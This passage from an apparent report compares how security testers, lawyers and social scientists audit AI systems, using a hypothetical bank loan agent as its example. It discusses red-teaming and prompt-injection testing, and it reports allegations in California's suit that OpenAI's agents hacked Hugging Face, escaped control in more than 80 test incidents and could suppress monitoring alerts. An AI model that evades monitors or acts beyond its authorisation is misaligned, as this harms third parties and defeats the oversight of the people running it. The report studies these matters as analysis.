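|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. There were few challenges at each level, so this could be chance, but it may also mean that a challenge's difficulty for human specialists is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

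### Lists, certificates and accreditation

Security bodies have extended their existing schemes to AI in different ways. OWASP, a volunteer community for software security, publishes free lists of common weaknesses. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks planted instructions ("prompt injection") first. Testers label their findings with OWASP's categories, which gives them a common vocabulary, but anyone can use the categories, whether or not they are competent.

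In 2025 ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, launched Advanced in AI Security Management, a credential for people who already hold CISM or CISSP, two established security certificates. The credential covers managing an organisation's AI security, so a holder may be well qualified to commission a test of the loan agent but unable to carry one out.

CREST, an international non-profit body that accredits firms, opened two AI schemes in the summer of 2026 that a buyer could easily confuse. The July scheme covers testers who use AI in their work. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reports that 69% of penetration-testing firms, which break into clients' systems with permission, already do this. The August scheme, Security Testing of AI, covers firms that test AI systems, and is the one the bank would need. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber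 firms* that CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. The scope covers the whole AI system, including its data sources, its tools and any other systems its output affects.

To qualify for the August scheme, a firm must hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. This requirement makes AI testing a branch of security testing, which is a claim to jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. A group of data scientists that tests only models would also have to qualify as penetration testers. CREST cannot keep such a group out of the market, but a bank that requires CREST accreditation in its contracts would exclude it.

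Singapore announced a broader scheme in May 2026 and planned to launch it by the third quarter. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, would accredit firms that test AI for uses such as healthcare, finance and hiring. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), from the country's Economic Development Board, explains that buyers struggle to identify capable firms because nobody has clearly defined what makes a firm qualified.

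### Harms without an attacker

Critics doubt that red teaming is one activity. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed cases from industry and found that basic questions about the term's meaning remained open. They warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection with little substance. A year later, Majumdar and colleagues still found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which favours public red teaming by outsiders, concedes that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". CREST's standard may bring some consistency, but it is only a few months old.

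The lack of a reporting standard makes published numbers hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Suppose each attempt on the loan agent has a 1% chance of working. A tester who makes one attempt per scenario will report about 1%. Another who makes 100 independent attempts per scenario, and counts the scenario as broken if any of them works, will report:

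1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Both testers are right about the same agent, but unless they publish how they counted, a bank choosing between two vendors might reject the safer one. The testers can also disagree about what counts as harm, which more testing will not resolve.

Another weakness, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), is that exercises end once harmful content appears, and reports rarely compare that content with what a person could have found by ordinary web search. This is a serious problem for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because the harm depends on what somebody does with the advice. It matters less for the loan agent, because the unauthorised payment is itself the harm.

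The neglect of accidents is more of a problem for the bank, since only one of its six faults needs an attacker. A tester might come across the double payment, but would have little reason to look at refusal letters. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming's narrow focus is recent. They describe red teaming as questioning assumptions, and say it should begin before anyone builds the system, with the question of whether it needs AI at all. They want lawyers, ethicists and subject specialists on the team, since many red teamers know little about law, language or culture.

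Bullwinkel and colleagues accept only part of this criticism. They list how to standardise reporting among the field's open questions and offer their five-part description as a start. But they distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, in which testers score many models on the same tasks. A team looking for new kinds of harm does not need comparable scores, so the criticism applies mainly to companies that publish attack success rates as if they measured safety.

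They also deny that red teaming requires an attacker. The "actor" in their threat model can be an ordinary user, and they think harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone works to extract it. In one exercise they played distressed people talking to a chatbot. In another they prompted an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, ran each prompt 50 times, and recorded the gender of the people in the images.

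A tester can find a crude stereotype in fifty images, but would need far more than fifty loan applications to establish a gap in approval rates like the bank's. Playing an honest applicant would help more with the refusal letters, because the tester would receive one. But a tester who did not know that the law requires reasons for a refusal would see nothing wrong with a letter that gave none.

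## Lawyers and the review of legal duties

The loan agent's fifth fault, sending refusal letters without reasons, is a fault only because a law requires the reasons. To a lawyer, the risk from an AI system is exposure to liability, the chance that a regulator or a customer can show the bank owed somebody a duty and failed to meet it. This changes which faults look serious, because a double payment of $2,000 may breach no duty to anyone, while leaving the same paragraph out of 8,000 letters could amount to 8,000 breaches.

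### The refusal letters, step by step

The lawyer first works out which law applies. For an American bank, this is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the detailed rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains under the Act. The lawyer also has to know which guidance is still in force. The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 on credit refusals by complex algorithms, but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a related circular from 2023 among the withdrawals. Regulation B still requires the bank to give reasons for refusing credit, though an employee who heard about the withdrawals might think that duty had ended.

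CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the bank to notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The letter must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant about the right to request them within 60 days. A letter without reasons can therefore be lawful if it mentions this right, but the bank's letters included neither.

The reasons must be the principal ones, and they must describe factors the bank actually considered. The rule and its official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, help the lawyer judge possible wordings:

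| Reason in the letter | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending policy" | No, it is not specific |
| "Your score on our system was too low" | No, it is not specific |
| "We obtained a credit report" | No, the letter must name the problem in the report |
| "Incomplete application" | Not if the bank had enough information to decide |
| "Length of residence" | Yes, if it was a principal reason |
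| "Age of automobile" | Yes, if it was a principal reason, even if its relevance is unclear |

The lawyer then compares the record with these requirements. This involves reading a sample of letters, checking their dates, interviewing whoever wrote the template, and finding out why the agent refused each applicant. The last task is the hardest. For scoring systems, which give an applicant points for each factor, the commentary suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The bank may use the average of applicants who only just passed, or the average of all applicants. These can produce different answers, as in this invented case:

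| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| Time in job | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 22 | 20 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 12 points, on existing debt, when compared with applicants who barely passed, but 16 points, on income, when compared with all applicants. Both methods are acceptable, but an applicant who learns that debt was the main problem may respond differently from one who learns it was income.

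A language model does not award points for each factor, so the bank needs another way to check that a stated reason is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model behaved. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that established tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In one such test, a data scientist at the bank would give the agent only the information behind the stated reason and see whether it still refuses the applicant. In another, the data scientist would remove that information and see whether the refusal goes away. If an applicant has a low income and large debts, and the agent would refuse for either one alone, a letter that mentions only income passes the first test and fails the second.

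Shanklin and colleagues also examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons. They found that the legal setting justified some of its choices and left others open. A lawyer can therefore tell the bank that its reasons must be accurate, but the regulation does not provide a complete test of accuracy for a complex model.

Finally, the lawyer advises the bank on what to change. The bank could rewrite the template and have ordinary software block any letter that lacks a reason from an approved list. It also has to decide whether to send corrected letters and whether to tell the regulator. The lawyer usually puts this advice in a confidential memorandum to the bank, whereas an accountant's opinion is often also meant for other readers.

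### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. The client can withhold them from opponents in court and generally from regulators. The argument for privilege is that it encourages candour. A bank that measures the gap in its approval rates creates evidence that a refused applicant could use, so without privilege it may prefer not to measure. HR Law Watch's *AI in Workforce Decisions* (2026) warns employers that a badly structured bias audit can become a plaintiff's "Exhibit A". But privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a regulator could still demand every refusal letter the bank sent.

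A 2026 ruling extended this protection far into technical work. Derek Mobley, who says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring platform and got none, sued the company for discrimination. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias tests, but in May Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the data, code and results were all privileged. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. Favro adds in *AI Governance* that Workday had limited access to people who needed the material for legal advice.

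The plaintiffs had argued that privilege protects communications, not facts, and that data scientists had written the code. Beeler accepted the principle but decided that the lawyers' selection of data could reveal their thinking. Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand, although some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs therefore could not see the tests and would struggle to repeat them, though they did get Workday's filings about its own workforce.

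*The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, calls the ruling a "roadmap" but notes that it does not bind other courts. A company that uses good test results to defend itself in court may also have to hand over the data. Courts have rejected privilege claims where lawyers were less involved. Favro describes one court that did so for 31 documents a criminal defendant had generated with Claude, and another that did so for a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs.

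To protect its tests, Workday had to restrict access to the results and keep them from regulators, which is close to the opposite of what outsiders need from assurance. A common compromise is to do the work in private and then publish a summary. National Law Review has published advice to start every significant audit with counsel and to issue non-privileged summaries after the company has agreed on corrections. Readers of such a summary cannot tell how many tests the lawyers commissioned or whether the least flattering one is missing. IAPP's *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* discusses the same protection for red teaming. If the bank's testers found the hidden-instruction attack under privilege, other banks using the same agent might never hear of it.

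A company can defend privilege more easily for the first search for faults than for the final report. A duty to publish specified results, like New York City's for bias audits, avoids part of the conflict because a company cannot escape the duty by having a lawyer commission the work.

### Law firms that sell AI audits

Some law firms have built services around these arguments. BNH.AI, a small firm of lawyers and data scientists, audited systems from traditional classifiers to generative AI. In ABA Journal's *Beyond the Hype*, two of the firm's partners, Brenda Leong and Andrew Burt, argue that lawyers should lead such work, though they admit they are biased. They say that regulations and case law on algorithmic bias in employment, housing and finance go back more than five decades, but that data scientists often apply new techniques that no court or regulator has accepted.

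One accepted technique fills gaps in demographic data by estimating people's race or ethnicity from their surnames and postcodes. Consumer lenders have used it for years. Lawyers value that track record because it makes an audit easier to defend, although a newer technique might be more accurate.

Other firms bring in technical help or sell testing of their own:

- Epstein Becker Green (2023) argued that nobody can expect data scientists to know enough changing law to ensure that an algorithm complies, and proposed that they work with lawyers and social scientists.
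- Fisher Phillips' *AI Bias Detection and Mitigation Program* (2025) offers audits by independent technical experts under attorney-client privilege.
- ZwillGen sells tests that cover performance, bias, privacy and security.
- DLA Piper's *Why businesses are seeking responsible AI testing* advertises "independent" testing alongside privileged analyses.

That last combination is awkward because a law firm owes loyalty to its client, while an independent auditor must be willing to publish a conclusion the client dislikes. Leong and Burt say outside counsel can sometimes serve as the independent auditor, but that in other cases this may look like a conflict of interest. They divided their own reports into a detailed analysis for the client, typically privileged, and a short summary for outsiders. This is reasonable for a client who wants advice, but it gives the public less evidence than the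 client receives.

### Reviews of companies' own safety frameworks

Lawyers can also check a company's voluntary promises. Many frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, counted 12 such companies in May 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they followed their frameworks.

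Homewood and colleagues distinguish this compliance review from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to control the risks. They rated six kinds of firm as possible compliance reviewers:

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants | Low | High | High | High | High |
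| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The paper credits law firms with experience of internal investigations, skill in interviewing staff, and legal privilege. It suggests using a Big Four firm alone, a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm, or, for the most comprehensive review, a Big Four firm with domain experts. Its ratings are judgements rather than measurements of actual reviews, and METR, which it names as a possible reviewer, employs at least one of its authors.

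Lawyers may be better than the table suggests at one part of the job, deciding what a commitment means. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which the company cannot breach because "may" does not oblige it to do anything. They recommend "if-then" commitments, which state what will trigger an action, and lawyers regularly draft such conditions. Lawyers would also recognise another problem raised in the paper, that a review could help someone prove negligence if it showed that a company knew about a possible harm and did nothing. Employees who understand this may tell a reviewer less.

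### California's suit against OpenAI

Breaking a voluntary promise can have legal consequences if the promise misled the public. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the suit relies on a state law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

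Neither law lists the safeguards an AI company needs. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lacked those "necessary to adequately protect the public" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), so the court may have to decide which ones were necessary. It would probably start with what OpenAI knew. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The court would need engineers and security testers to explain which weaknesses in that environment the company could have found beforehand.

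Other companies' practices could also matter in the case. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that it followed normal practice, and California could reply that normal practice was inadequate. If a court order or settlement requires specific safeguards, other companies' lawyers may start treating them as a minimum.

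The orders may matter more than the fines. California wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, and the total depends on what counts as a violation. Xinhua reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators, in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be:

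80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If the court instead counted a million misled users, it would be $5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The case gives companies conflicting lessons about disclosure. California criticises OpenAI for not disclosing incidents, but according to Boone the complaint also uses OpenAI's own report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to publish less.

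These are still allegations, and another case might define adequate safeguards differently. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence and strict liability. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, but a company can be strictly liable even if it did.

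### Lawful but unsafe

The main objection to leaving AI assurance to lawyers is that a system can meet every legal duty and still do harm. The law can also change while the system stays the same. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for unintentional adverse impact on a group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a new rule removed the test from 21 July 2026. If the loan agent approved 60% of one group and 45% of another all year, the change reduced the bank's exposure under the federal regulation, but the applicants fared no better.

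The bank's lawyer would also have to consider state law, because Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that numerous state laws still recognise this kind of liability. Consumer lawyers also dispute the CFPB's view that the Act does not cover it, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the test in Regulation B back to 1977. The legal answer therefore depends on the date, the state and perhaps a future court ruling, none of which affects the gap in approval rates.

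Lawyers can reply that only legal duties can be enforced. The bank may ignore an engineer who recommends a reference number to prevent double payments, but if its contract with its software vendor requires the number, the bank can enforce that requirement. The refusal letters show that a duty can also influence design. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports criticism that the letters rarely help consumers, but finds that the duty to explain has strongly shaped how lenders use algorithms.

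The reply is right about compulsion but overstates its importance. An insurer can refuse cover, and a customer can go elsewhere, without proving that anybody broke the law. Enforcement also tends to come late. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Private lawsuits depend on people knowing they have a claim, and an applicant whom the agent wrongly refused has no reason to call a lawyer if they assume the bank was right.

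## Social scientists and the study of effects on people

The sixth fault is that when the loan agent wrongly refuses someone who never appeals, nothing in the bank's records distinguishes that refusal from a correct one. The bank sees thousands of refusals and very few appeals, so its managers conclude that the agent is accurate.

Social scientists object to this conclusion on two grounds. They argue that a concept such as accuracy, fairness or harm needs a definition and a tested measure before anyone scores it, and that the bank used the number it already had. They also argue that harm appears when people use a system or live with its decisions, and that these are often people its builders never meet.

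### What a low appeal count means

British bank lending offers a parallel. In 2011 the largest banks agreed to let small businesses appeal when they were refused credit, and an outside reviewer, Russel Griggs, monitored the process. RBS's *Bank lending returns to normal says independent appeals reviewer* (2013) reports that the banks declined 102,900 of 735,000 applications in the year to March 2013. Businesses appealed only 3,311 refusals. The banks upheld nearly 40% of those appeals, though usually on terms very different from the original request.

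The press had already treated a low appeal rate as good news. City AM's *Banks deemed open to lending*, which covers the scheme's early period, reported that only 2% of rejected firms had appealed and that just 0.2% of firms seeking credit had been refused both initially and on appeal. The arithmetic is correct (14% × 2% × 60% ≈ 0.17%), but the 0.2% figure leaves out every firm that accepted the first refusal, and almost 14% of applications still ended without credit.

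*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which draws its examples from automated driving, describes two errors that also apply here. The event that people count may not represent the claim they make, and nobody may have defined the opportunities for it to happen. The 3,311 appeals were 0.5% of applications and 3% of refusals, but only 13% of small firms knew that the appeals process existed. If refused firms were no better informed than the rest, the appeal rate among those who knew they could appeal was:

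3,311 ÷ (0.13 × 102,900) ≈ 25%

Griggs later examined a sample of refusals that nobody had appealed, as the loan agent's owners should do. Between 2% and 5% had a case for reconsideration. In a debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2014), the MP Andrew Stunell compared this with one bank, which had refused about 50,000 applications in 2013, received 1,063 appeals and overturned 117 decisions. At Griggs's rates, about 1,000 to 2,500 more refusals had a case for reconsideration (Stunell said 10,000 to 25,000, which is ten times too high). Not all of those firms would have won an appeal, but if even one in five had, they would have outnumbered the 117 that did win.

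Some of the reasons for not appealing had nothing to do with whether the bank was right. One firm in Stunell's constituency needed money for a short period, and an appeal would have taken too long to be useful. Government research found that 37% of businesses gave up looking for finance after their first rejection.

Health insurance shows a similar pattern. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, only 11.5% of refusals to authorise treatment in these private American plans were appealed, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the refusals that nobody appealed. The low appeal rate doesn't show that those refusals were correct, either.

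### From a concept to a score

An appeal count has low construct validity as a measure of accuracy because it also depends on who knows about appeals and has the time to make one. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for the general mistake of treating a convenient number as a valid measure without evidence.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement challenge. Political scientists have spent decades measuring things like democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from that work with four levels. For the loan agent, they might be:

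1. **Background concept:** everything people mean by a "wrong refusal". The bank may mean one that broke its lending policy, and an applicant may mean one given to somebody who would have repaid.
2. **Systematised concept:** an explicit definition. The bank might call a refusal wrong if a trained loan officer, using the same documents and the written policy, would have approved the loan.
3. **Measurement instruments:** the procedure. Two officers review each file without seeing the agent's decision, and a third settles disagreements.
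4. **Measurements:** the results from a particular set of files.

To get from the third level to the fourth, the bank has to choose a population and a way of sampling it. Suppose it draws 400 files at random from 8,000 refusals that nobody appealed, and the officers find that 16 of the refusals were wrong. The bank would then estimate that 4% of the 8,000, or 320 people, were wrongly refused, with a 95% range of roughly 170 to 470.

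Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. They would first choose the groups, then look to fields such as sociolinguistics for patterns that make text demeaning, such as comparing a group to animals. Annotators would count each pattern in a system's outputs. People from the groups concerned could object to the list before the counting started, which is much easier than objecting to finished software. They might point out, for example, that the list omits the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational".

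According to the paper, AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Two widely used stereotype benchmarks had only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the paid annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counted as one. Scores on some tests of mathematical reasoning depended partly on how often particular numbers occurred in a model's training data.

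The last step is to question the measure itself. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity, which the bank could use to examine its appeal count:

| Validity | Question | The appeal count |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | At first, since people with a grievance tend to complain |
| Content | Does it cover the concept and nothing else? | No, it omits people who gave up |
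| Convergent | Does it agree with a validated measure of the same thing? | The bank can compare it with the officers' review |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other things? | It may mostly track who knows about appeals |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | Appeals should rise after a fault known to cause wrong refusals |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Where appeals are rare, few refused applicants should get the same loan from a similar lender |
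| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Managers whose bonus depends on few appeals may make appealing harder |

The paper makes a modest claim to jurisdiction. Written mostly by people at Microsoft Research, it tells AI researchers that they can use the framework without consulting a social scientist, although it recommends consulting one when the stakes are high. This is close to what Abbott calls intellectual jurisdiction, with social scientists supplying the theory of measurement and data scientists continuing to do the measuring. The paper also warns against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, such as competency exams, without adapting them.

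### Tests with users

A valid measure can still miss harm if it isn't used where the harm occurs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to compare different settings for measurement in a pilot called ARIA. Technical.ly reported that about 20 people would contribute, including social scientists, cognitive scientists, computer scientists and statisticians. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. The testers used scripted prompts, deliberate attempts to break the applications' rules, and "field testing", in which people used the applications for realistic tasks of their own.

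NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk. Each application had a different task, so only the scores within a row are comparable:

| Application | Scripted prompts | Attempts to break it | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

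The scripted prompts made the travel planner look much safer than it was with users. All five prompts were about a trip to Baltimore, whereas users asked about their own journeys. The meal planner looked less safe with the script than with users, possibly because its script was unusually demanding. The prompts included requests for hamburgers and hot dogs for people with nut allergies and coeliac disease, and at one point for meat "the more raw, the better". Tests with users do not always find more harm, but in all three cases the scripted results poorly reflected what happened in use.

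The field-testing scores combine trained annotators' ratings with users' answers to a questionnaire. Users reported less trouble than the annotators found for the travel and meal planners (1.67 against 3.06 and 2.03 against 3.56, respectively). The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but it suggests that asking users whether they are satisfied would not have been enough.

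Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for such unnoticed problems in 100,000 real conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. An AI model labelled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. A company that watched only for complaints and corrections would have caught 12%, and the rest were mixed. Many of the users who gave no sign had sent a single message and left. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures fell to 50%.

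Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The newer models failed much less often, but most of their failures were again invisible. This second result is weaker because nobody was there to read the new answers and object.

Making a product more pleasant can make such failures more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed similar to those of more reliable models.

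Other effects build up slowly. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that scripted tests remove human variability and can miss changes in how much people rely on a system. The bank's loan officers might check the agent's refusals carefully in January and hardly at all by June. An observer who sat with them in both months would notice this change, which testing the agent would not reveal.

### Field experiments, from landlords to platforms

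Social scientists need the bank's permission to watch the officers, but they can run an audit study without it. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces the audit study to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who developed it in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. Mökander's history of such experiments starts two decades earlier. Researchers send out made-up résumés, and they also hire testers who go in person to rent a home or ask for a mortgage. Résumés give cleaner evidence because any two testers differ in more than their race.

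For the loan agent, a researcher could submit pairs of applications with the same income, debts and loan purpose under different names. A difference in how the agent treated the two applications could not come from one group asking for riskier kinds of loan, which the impact ratio cannot rule out. But the experiment would miss the sixth fault, because made-up applicants do not get discouraged. Somebody would have to interview real applicants to find it.

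The method depends on deception, because employers and landlords do not know they are in a study. Even those who do not discriminate waste time on it. Researchers generally accept this because the evidence is so important, but there are limits. Sandvig and colleagues describe a case in which the owners of two dozen New York restaurants sued after a business professor sent restaurants false claims of food poisoning to study their customer service.

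When Sandvig and colleagues proposed extending audit studies to online platforms, they noted an important change. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, whereas a study of a search engine targets one powerful company that may fight back. They considered five designs:

- **Code audit:** researchers read the algorithm. This rarely settles the matter, because discrimination can depend on the data as well as the code.
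- **User survey:** researchers ask users what the platform showed them, which relies on memory and honesty.
- **Scraping:** a program sends the platform repeated queries and records the results.
- **Sock puppets:** programs pose as users with different characteristics.
- **Crowdsourcing:** many real people carry out set tasks and pass on the results.

They preferred crowdsourcing, partly because programs that scrape a site or pose as users risked breaking an American law against unauthorised computer access. Urman et al. (2024) note that courts have found classic audit studies legal and that these studies are often the only reliable way to document discrimination. Made-up loan applications are probably riskier than made-up résumés, because a forged payslip could count as fraud even if the researcher never took the money.

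### Whose audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues compared 341 academic audit studies, published from 2018 to 2022, with the work of auditors outside universities:

| Auditor | Typical methods | Documented results |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Mostly quantitative tests | Often unclear, with occasional reforms |
| Journalists | Data collection, interviews, documents | Regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms |
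| Civil society | Interviews, forensics, records requests, campaigns | Lawsuits won, moratoriums, systems abolished |
| Government | Documents, interviews, tests | Fines and standards |
| Consultants | Assessment frameworks, documents | Mostly unclear |

Journalists had the most impact. Work by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing, and helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants. Among civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against algorithmic cuts to disability support in Idaho. Law firms' results depended on whom they worked for. Foxglove, a non-profit that acts for people harmed by technology, helped to overturn a British exam-grading algorithm, but much of what commercial firms achieve is confidential.

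Birhane and colleagues attribute an audit's impact less to its timing than to its aims, such as naming a specific target and making specific demands. They found that relationships with the people affected also mattered. One of their examples is an audit that the hiring company HireVue commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue set the scope, and critics found the result too general to support any demand. HireVue announced an end to its analysis of applicants' faces only after a campaign group complained to a federal regulator.

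The comparison is probably unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings for academic studies, good and bad, but chose prominent examples of work by everyone else. They also left out specialist journals in sociology and economics, where many social scientists publish. Impact doesn't prove accuracy either, since a mistaken investigation can still force a company to change its product. But Birhane and colleagues do say that The Markup's audits were often more thorough and reproducible than some academic ones.

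Academics in the sample seldom studied the people around a system. Only 15 of the abstracts described such studies, and six of those mentioned interviews, workshops or similar methods. In one study, researchers held workshops on child welfare algorithms with affected families and the staff who served them.

### Slow work without a pass mark

Companies can object that this work takes too long for products that change every few months. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) offers a faster method, which sorts Reddit comments about AI into types of harm, but it acknowledges that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling individual reports about a system, which can reveal patterns that no single report would show. Both methods need people to come forward, which the bank's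 refused applicants did not do. The bank could instead telephone a random sample of 200 of them in a couple of weeks.

The interviews might also show that fixing the refusal letters is not enough. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes a loan applicant who receives lawful reasons but cannot contest them, because she cannot check the lender's data or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants.

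Standardisation is harder. In 111 of the 741 initial judgements in NIST's pilot, annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. Wallach and colleagues reply that their framework standardises the measurement process, which makes it easier to see when two results are comparable. Others have published more detailed guidance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and produced a checklist for construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI. The bank could run a similar trial by sending a random half of its loan applications to human officers and following both groups of applicants for a year.

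Access to data remains the most serious obstacle. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms, but it does not cover a bank's loan agent. Some lenders do cooperate. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) used records of 125,345 applications, including refused ones, from a lender whose decisions were fully automated. Even that data could not show which refused applicants would have repaid, because they never received the loan. To find out, a lender would have to approve some of them at random. Two hundred loans of $2,000 would put $400,000 at risk and could leave some borrowers with debts they cannot afford.

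Finally, these studies seldom end in a pass or a fail. ARIA is not a certification programme, according to its plan as reported in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. A bank's managers may reasonably ask what they should do with a set of interviews. They could agree on a limit beforehand, such as suspending the agent if more than 3% of unappealed refusals prove wrong. A social scientist can measure that percentage but has no special authority to choose the limit. In the 2014 debate, Stunell thought Griggs's 2% to 5% showed that too few firms were appealing, while the minister who replied thought it suggested no significant problem.

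## Rules and credentials that decide who may audit

Nobody needs a general licence to examine AI systems, so an accountant, a security tester and a sociologist could all offer the bank an AI audit. The choice narrows when a government, a regulator or a large customer says whose report it will accept. Different bodies have written these rules, and each rule makes entry easier for some occupations than others.

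### The White House accord

The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 has the loosest entry requirement. It is two pages long, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks it calls for around frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
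2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

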